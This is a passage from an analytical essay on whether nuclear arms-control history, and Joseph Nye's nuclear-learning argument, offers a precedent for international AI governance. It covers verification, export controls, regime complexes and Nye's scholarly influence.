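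A secret data centre would be a serious problem, because secret facilities were also the main weakness of nuclear verification. The IAEA's first system for NPT members concentrated on the facilities that states declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb while under inspection, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and the agency found out only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, inspectors learned of secret sites mainly from intelligence agencies. Baker knows of no major failure by the stronger system that followed, though he admits that the record would not include violations nobody discovered.

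The critics therefore overrate nuclear verification. Counting nuclear material worked where states gave inspectors access to it, but much of the remaining verification depended on spies. These limits make imperfect verification of AI easier to defend, but they do not show that it would be good enough. AI inspectors would have the same difficulty with whatever states hid, and fewer ways to find it.

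### Supplier restraint between rivals

In his 2024 column, Nye cited the 1978 suppliers' agreement as part of his precedent for AI. The United States and China, the leading suppliers of AI, also restrict exports, but they do so separately.

In 2020 China added personalised recommendation algorithms, the kind TikTok depends on, to its list of restricted exports. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Controls on chips face a problem that the nuclear suppliers never had, because a buyer of compute can leave the chips in another country and use them over the internet, whereas plutonium has to be delivered.

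The nuclear suppliers of 1978, including both superpowers, agreed on common guidelines to keep third countries from turning civilian technology into weapons. The United States and China are rivals that impose their controls separately, and the American controls target China itself.

The American controls may slow China down, though Horowitz and Kahn point out that export controls also give other countries a reason to develop substitutes. Even if the controls succeed, they will be poor evidence for supplier restraint, because the United States is using the choke point to stay ahead of another supplier.

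The two governments have also diverged on AI policy more generally. The National Institute for Public Policy recounts that Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. In May, the Department of Commerce withdrew the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to many countries, two days before it was due to take effect. In July, Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented a separate plan for global AI governance. A common rule would probably have to start with buyers whom both countries fear.

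### Why the Baruch Plan failed and the NPT succeeded

According to the three-part objection, nuclear controls succeeded mostly because of the nature of the technology. Yet the Baruch Plan failed when conditions for control were, in three respects, better than they would ever be again. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, fissile material was scarce, and there was almost no civilian nuclear industry that could conceal a weapons program.

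Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, in *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025), give a political explanation, which Hatz summarises. They too stress the Soviet suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. The plan's terms gave grounds for that suspicion. According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, the Soviets would have lost their veto on the matter, given up the chance to build a bomb and admitted intrusive inspectors, in return for a promise that the Americans would eventually disarm.

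When serious negotiations on the NPT began in Geneva in 1965, both superpowers had large arsenals and feared that more countries would acquire the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* calls their cooperation a tacit partnership. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean. They also warn that rivals will see a proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's lead.

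The critics can fairly reply that their three conditions were necessary even if they were not sufficient, but then better chip verification alone would not produce a treaty. The RAND account fits the learning claim better than the precedent claim, since its main point is that governments came to see their interests differently. It does not establish how much of that change came from learning, because the Soviet Union may have understood nuclear weapons better in 1965 than in 1946, but it also had far more of them.

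### Speed and the lack of a shared shock

One difficulty with the learning claim is that AI may change faster than governments can learn. McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), points out that the non-proliferation framework took about 25 years to negotiate and put into effect. Fujimoto and Benz repeat a warning by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that AI may change substantially while diplomats are negotiating. If governments again need two decades, they could end up with rules for systems that developers replaced long ago.

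RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, published the more hopeful view that AI regulators can learn from the IAEA and need not repeat decades of back and forth. The agency's reforms after the Iraqi failure partly support this. It quickly began to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples, but changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer, and some countries have still not accepted them. Baker concludes that states should set up a limited verification system for AI early and give it flexible powers, so that they can strengthen it quickly when the political will appears.

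AI has also had no disaster comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the bombings of 1945, and observed in 2024 that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. Stewart argues that states will not act together until they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. In 2023 he thought nobody had yet shown a credible way that AI could destroy the world.

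Hiroshima alone did not produce agreement, however. The Baruch Plan, proposed the following year, failed, and the first significant treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. Agreement seems to have come because the same event frightened leaders on both sides. A near miss with AI could have that effect, but only if American and Chinese leaders understood it in the same way.

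Stewart's point is close to Nye's, since both describe how governments came to act on a danger. Other critics also reject nuclear institutions as models for AI but still draw lessons from nuclear history. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share AI safety technology, as the United States shared the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) rejects templates from other dangerous technologies because AI spreads at almost no cost, but its proposal for an independent research institution cites RAND's role in nuclear strategy.

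### Hatz's review

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, offers the most general reply to the critics. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws lessons for AI governance from the nuclear domain, and added works from the reference lists. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations about AI. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

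Some works on the nuclear analogy study the early years of a transformative technology, including physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret. Others deal with international security and strategy. A third group considers international institutions and agreements, often with the IAEA as the model, and a fourth draws lessons from nuclear power for domestic safety regulation, such as who should pay for a catastrophic accident.

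Hatz finds that much of this work does not depend on a close similarity between the technologies. Nuclear history can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. It can also supply warnings, such as the fate of the Baruch Plan. Here the differences between the technologies are useful, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, nuclear history can make bold options respectable. If governments once seriously discussed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, a similar proposal for compute is at least open to discussion.

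Her selection favours the analogy because it would have excluded an article that simply rejected the comparison. The 43 works therefore show how people use nuclear history more than whether they are right to use it. A nuclear concept can also mislead, as Nye thought deterrence had in cyberspace.

Hatz's finding supports only a weak form of the precedent claim. Anyone can take an idea from the NPT without showing that AI resembles uranium, but to recommend an NPT for AI, they need to show that the relevant parts would work. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager make the stronger claim that non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for governing powerful technologies with military implications. A strong record with nuclear weapons is a reason to examine this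 option first, but whether it would work for AI depends on chips, copying and inspection, and Hatz's argument does not help with those questions.

The learning claim needs less defence against this objection because it depends on the governments being in similar positions, not on the technologies being alike. Hatz's three uses of the analogy do not show that the governments' positions are similar, since they concern what analysts can learn from nuclear history, and Nye's claim is about how governments learned. The RAND comparison of 1946 with the 1960s supports him more directly than the analogy's general usefulness does. In 2024 Nye wrote that the nuclear precedent "suggests some paths", which commits him to little more than the weak form of the precedent claim.

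## Nye's influence on the study of technology governance

Evidence of Nye's influence is easy to find in the study of cyber conflict, where Harknett and Soesanto argued with him by name and Uribe and colleagues built on his account of deterrence. It is much harder to find in work on AI. Many scholars now draw on nuclear history when they write about AI, as Nye had done on other subjects since the 1980s, but this doesn't show that they got the idea from him. Better evidence would be that they cite his nuclear comparisons or use concepts he developed, or that he taught them or brought them together.

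### Few citations in work on AI

The reference list of Hatz's review contains no work by Nye, partly because she limited her selection to journal articles, preprints and reports mainly about AI. Nye's 2011 article is about cyber security, and his 2024 column appeared in newspapers. Her list also omits *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), a prominent Foreign Affairs essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison on what governments can learn about AI from nuclear history. Nye's absence therefore means little by itself.

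The works she discusses could still cite him, so their own references are a better test. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas, then a doctoral researcher in law at Copenhagen, drew three lessons from the control of nuclear weapons. Norms can slow a weapon's spread once institutions support them. Organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. Many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the ordinary operation of complex systems, so promises of meaningful human control offer little protection.

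The lesson about experts is close to Nye's remark in 2011 that informal meetings of scientists had helped the superpowers learn. But instead of Nye, Maas cites Emanuel Adler and Peter Haas, who wrote in 1992 about "epistemic communities", networks of experts whose shared ideas shape how governments understand a problem. Nye (2014) also cited Adler and Haas on this subject, in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities*. The resemblance probably comes from this common source.

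Vermeer does not cite Nye either, although he compares AI with both nuclear technology and the internet, which Nye had compared with each other. Vermeer relies partly on an earlier paper by Maas when discussing the spread of nuclear weapons and the value of expert communities.

Two works are a small sample, but both authors would have had an obvious reason to cite Nye if they were building on his work. The literature on AI also seems to have started from a different part of nuclear history. According to Hatz, early studies often dealt with the 1940s. In 2015, for example, Katja Grace examined the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to prevent nuclear catastrophe before anyone had built a bomb, and found that they had limited or ambiguous success. Nye's lessons come mostly from the next three decades, when governments already had nuclear weapons and were learning to live with them. More recent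 studies examine the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties, which are closer to the material Nye used. Hatz connects this shift with the rapid development of AI.

### Regimes and regime complexes

Nye's work on international institutions has a clearer connection with the study of AI. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), he and Robert Keohane analysed politics among states whose economies depend on one another. In his memorial essay *Joseph S. Nye Jr*, Keohane (2025) recalls one of their main arguments, that the state less dependent on a relationship can use this as leverage against its partner and in shaping international institutions.

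Regime theory, which grew partly out of that book, deals with such institutions. A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that govern an issue in international affairs. No world government enforces a regime, but states may still follow it because it makes agreements easier to reach, gives each side information about what the others are doing and helps expose cheating. The treaty, inspections and export rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons form one such regime.

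Some issues have several partly overlapping regimes with no single body above them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor called this a "regime complex" in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources. Keohane and Victor applied the idea to climate change in 2011, and Nye cited them when he applied it to cyberspace in 2014. His paper was the first in the research series of the Global Commission on Internet Governance, which two think tanks had launched that January.

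Nye thought it too simple to see internet governance, as many people then did, as a contest between the United Nations and a looser system in which companies and engineers had a say alongside governments. Western governments, which favoured the looser system, had lost a vote 89 to 55 at a conference in Dubai in December 2012, and commentators worried about a new cold war. Nye mapped the many bodies involved, from the World Trade Organization to engineers' standards groups, and rated seven issues on four scales. Depth is how coherent the rules are, and breadth is how many states and other actors have accepted them. Fabric is tight where states are in control and loose where private actors are. Compliance is how widely actors follow the rules.

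| Issue | Compliance | Breadth | Depth | Fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names and standards | High | High | High | Loose |
| Crime | Mixed | Medium | High | Mixed |
| Privacy | Mixed | Low | Medium | Mixed |
| Human rights | Low | Medium | Medium | Loose |
| War and sabotage | Low | Low | Medium | Tight |
| Espionage | Low | Low | Low | Mixed |
| Content control | Low | Low | Low | Loose |

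The ratings are rough. Nye's text, for instance, describes compliance with the laws of war as mixed, while his table rates it as low. Still, he explained well why domain names and standards differ from the other areas. States have a strong common interest in being connected, and none had found that it would gain by leaving the system. On espionage, their interests diverge. Nye therefore thought that a treaty covering all of cyberspace could do more harm than good. With separate arrangements, China and the United States could do business online while disagreeing about censorship.

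The nuclear analogy appears in the same paper, where Nye discusses how states come to understand their interests. He judged that states had learned roughly as much about cyberspace as they had about nuclear technology by 1960, three years before the test ban and eight before the NPT. Taken literally, this comparison would have put the first cyber arms control treaty in about 2017, but governments have still not concluded one. Nye added, however, that cyberspace was more complicated because private actors had a much larger role in it.

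Regime complexes became popular in writing on AI as enthusiasm for a single agency faded. In spring 2023, OpenAI's founders had proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence. Less than a year later, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued that the problems were too varied, and relations between the major powers too poor, for one body to handle. They expected different institutions to assess the science, set standards, share the benefits of AI and protect collective security. Governments could then make progress on some tasks while others stalled. The drawback is that nobody coordinates the institutions, so states can choose the forum that suits them or set up rival ones.

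In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick take their definition of a regime complex from Karen Alter and Raustiala. They cite Nye's 2014 paper for the example of cyberspace, but call it a cautionary tale about how discord among major powers can lead to extreme fragmentation. Nye thought many of the fears of 2012 were overstated, and he valued loose arrangements for their flexibility. The internet's technical core has held together since then, but the security agreements of 2015 fared badly, which gives some support to Klein and Patrick's gloomier view.

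Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, call the existing arrangements for AI a weak regime complex. Some bodies build on each other's work, but most operate separately, and voluntary commitments often lead to little. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to put the proposed policies into practice. Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the links between existing bodies before creating new ones. They reject an IAEA for AI because they think central institutions adapt too slowly and AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. Their preferred precedent is climate policy, which came to rely more on local governments and companies after states failed to reach a meaningful global agreement at Copenhagen in 2009. They cite nothing by Nye, but they cite three works that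 Keohane co-wrote, including the 2011 article on climate.

"Regime complex" is now an ordinary term in the field. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, maps AI institutions along the established dimensions of regime complexes and compares them with the arrangements for other global problems. Hatz's review, in the same handbook, cites Geith, Klein and Patrick, and a 2020 article by Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp for the idea that AI governance may take this form. Her definition of a regime complex closely follows the one Raustiala and Victor gave in 2004. Maas has also written a book on the subject, and the summary in LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* adds that AI may change international law itself while governments are trying to use that law to control AI, a complication that did not arise for Nye's map.

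Nye helped to found the theory behind this literature and was early to apply the idea of a regime complex to a digital technology, but he did not invent the term, and writers on AI mostly learned it from others. They could still make more use of his 2014 paper, which explains why cyberspace had one strong regime, the domain name system, among many weak ones. AI has no obvious counterpart to that system, and a country's AI models work just as well if its rivals follow different rules. If Nye was right about why states cooperated on domain names, a regime complex for AI may remain weak even if its institutions coordinate well.

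The idea of a regime complex counts against the precedent claim if that claim means that AI should have a single powerful agency. The idea is easier to reconcile with Nye's 2024 column, which used nuclear examples that states had created separately over about twenty years: a treaty, an inspectorate and an agreement among suppliers. Roberts and colleagues point out that even the IAEA gained substantial powers only after states concluded the NPT, more than a decade after the agency was founded.

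Nye and Keohane's idea of unequal dependence also helps explain current AI policy. Keohane argues that a state that uses trade as a weapon gives large partners such as China a reason to become self-reliant, even at great expense. He does not mention AI, but American controls on chip exports fit his argument well.

### Aspen and Harvard

Nye helped found the Aspen Strategy Group in the 1980s, and its 2024 workshop brought together a well-connected audience to discuss AI. A convener can influence what participants think about without being cited afterwards. But the sessions were off the record, so outsiders cannot trace how the discussion affected policy or research.

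Graham Allison, who took part, illustrates the difficulty. He and Nye were colleagues at Harvard's Kennedy School for decades, and in 1985 they and Albert Carnesale edited *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, a book on how to avoid nuclear war. In their 2023 essay, Kissinger and Allison argued that nuclear history offered leaders the best available guidance on AI, although they thought the differences between the technologies were at least as important as the similarities. They urged the United States and China to begin talks. Nye's column the following year struck a similar balance. But neither Kissinger nor Allison needed Nye to introduce him to nuclear history, since Kissinger had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union and Allison had made his name with a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Any influence between Allison and Nye on AI could have run in either direction.

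The same caution applies to Nye's teaching and collaborations. In 2017 the Kennedy School's Belfer Center published a study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan that drew lessons for AI from how the American government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. The method resembles Nye's and the study came from the school where he had been dean, but neither fact shows that he inspired it. Maas cites work on nuclear accidents by Scott Sagan, who co-wrote *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983) with Nye and others, but Sagan took the theory of normal accidents from the sociologist Charles Perrow.

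Nye also had a less obvious influence through the journal *International Organization*. He chaired its board of editors in 1973–74, when, according to Keohane, it was becoming a major journal of international relations. It later published the 1992 work on epistemic communities and Raustiala and Victor's article on regime complexes, two ideas that researchers now apply to AI. Nye had left the board by then and deserves no credit for those articles, but he had helped build the journal in which scholars developed these ideas.

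### What colleagues remembered

Nye died on 6 May 2025, and *International Organization* published Keohane's memorial essay that August. Keohane writes mostly about interdependence and soft power. He gives one sentence to Nye's work on nuclear proliferation and the ethics of nuclear strategy. He does not mention cyber conflict, AI or nuclear learning, although the same journal had published Nye's 1987 article on nuclear learning. His closest remark to technology governance is that China's communications platforms, such as TikTok, can be seen as an attempt to gain soft power. Harvard's Weatherhead Center also put soft power first.

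Keohane was writing a memorial to a man he calls his best friend, so he had every reason to include anything he thought would add to Nye's reputation. His omissions are therefore more informative than his emphasis on interdependence, which is natural because he and Nye wrote about it together. The omission of AI means little, because Nye came to the subject at the very end of his career. The omission of cyber conflict is more surprising after more than a decade of articles and public debate. Keohane was writing for scholars of international relations, and he may have regarded this work as policy advice that mattered less to them than Nye's theories.
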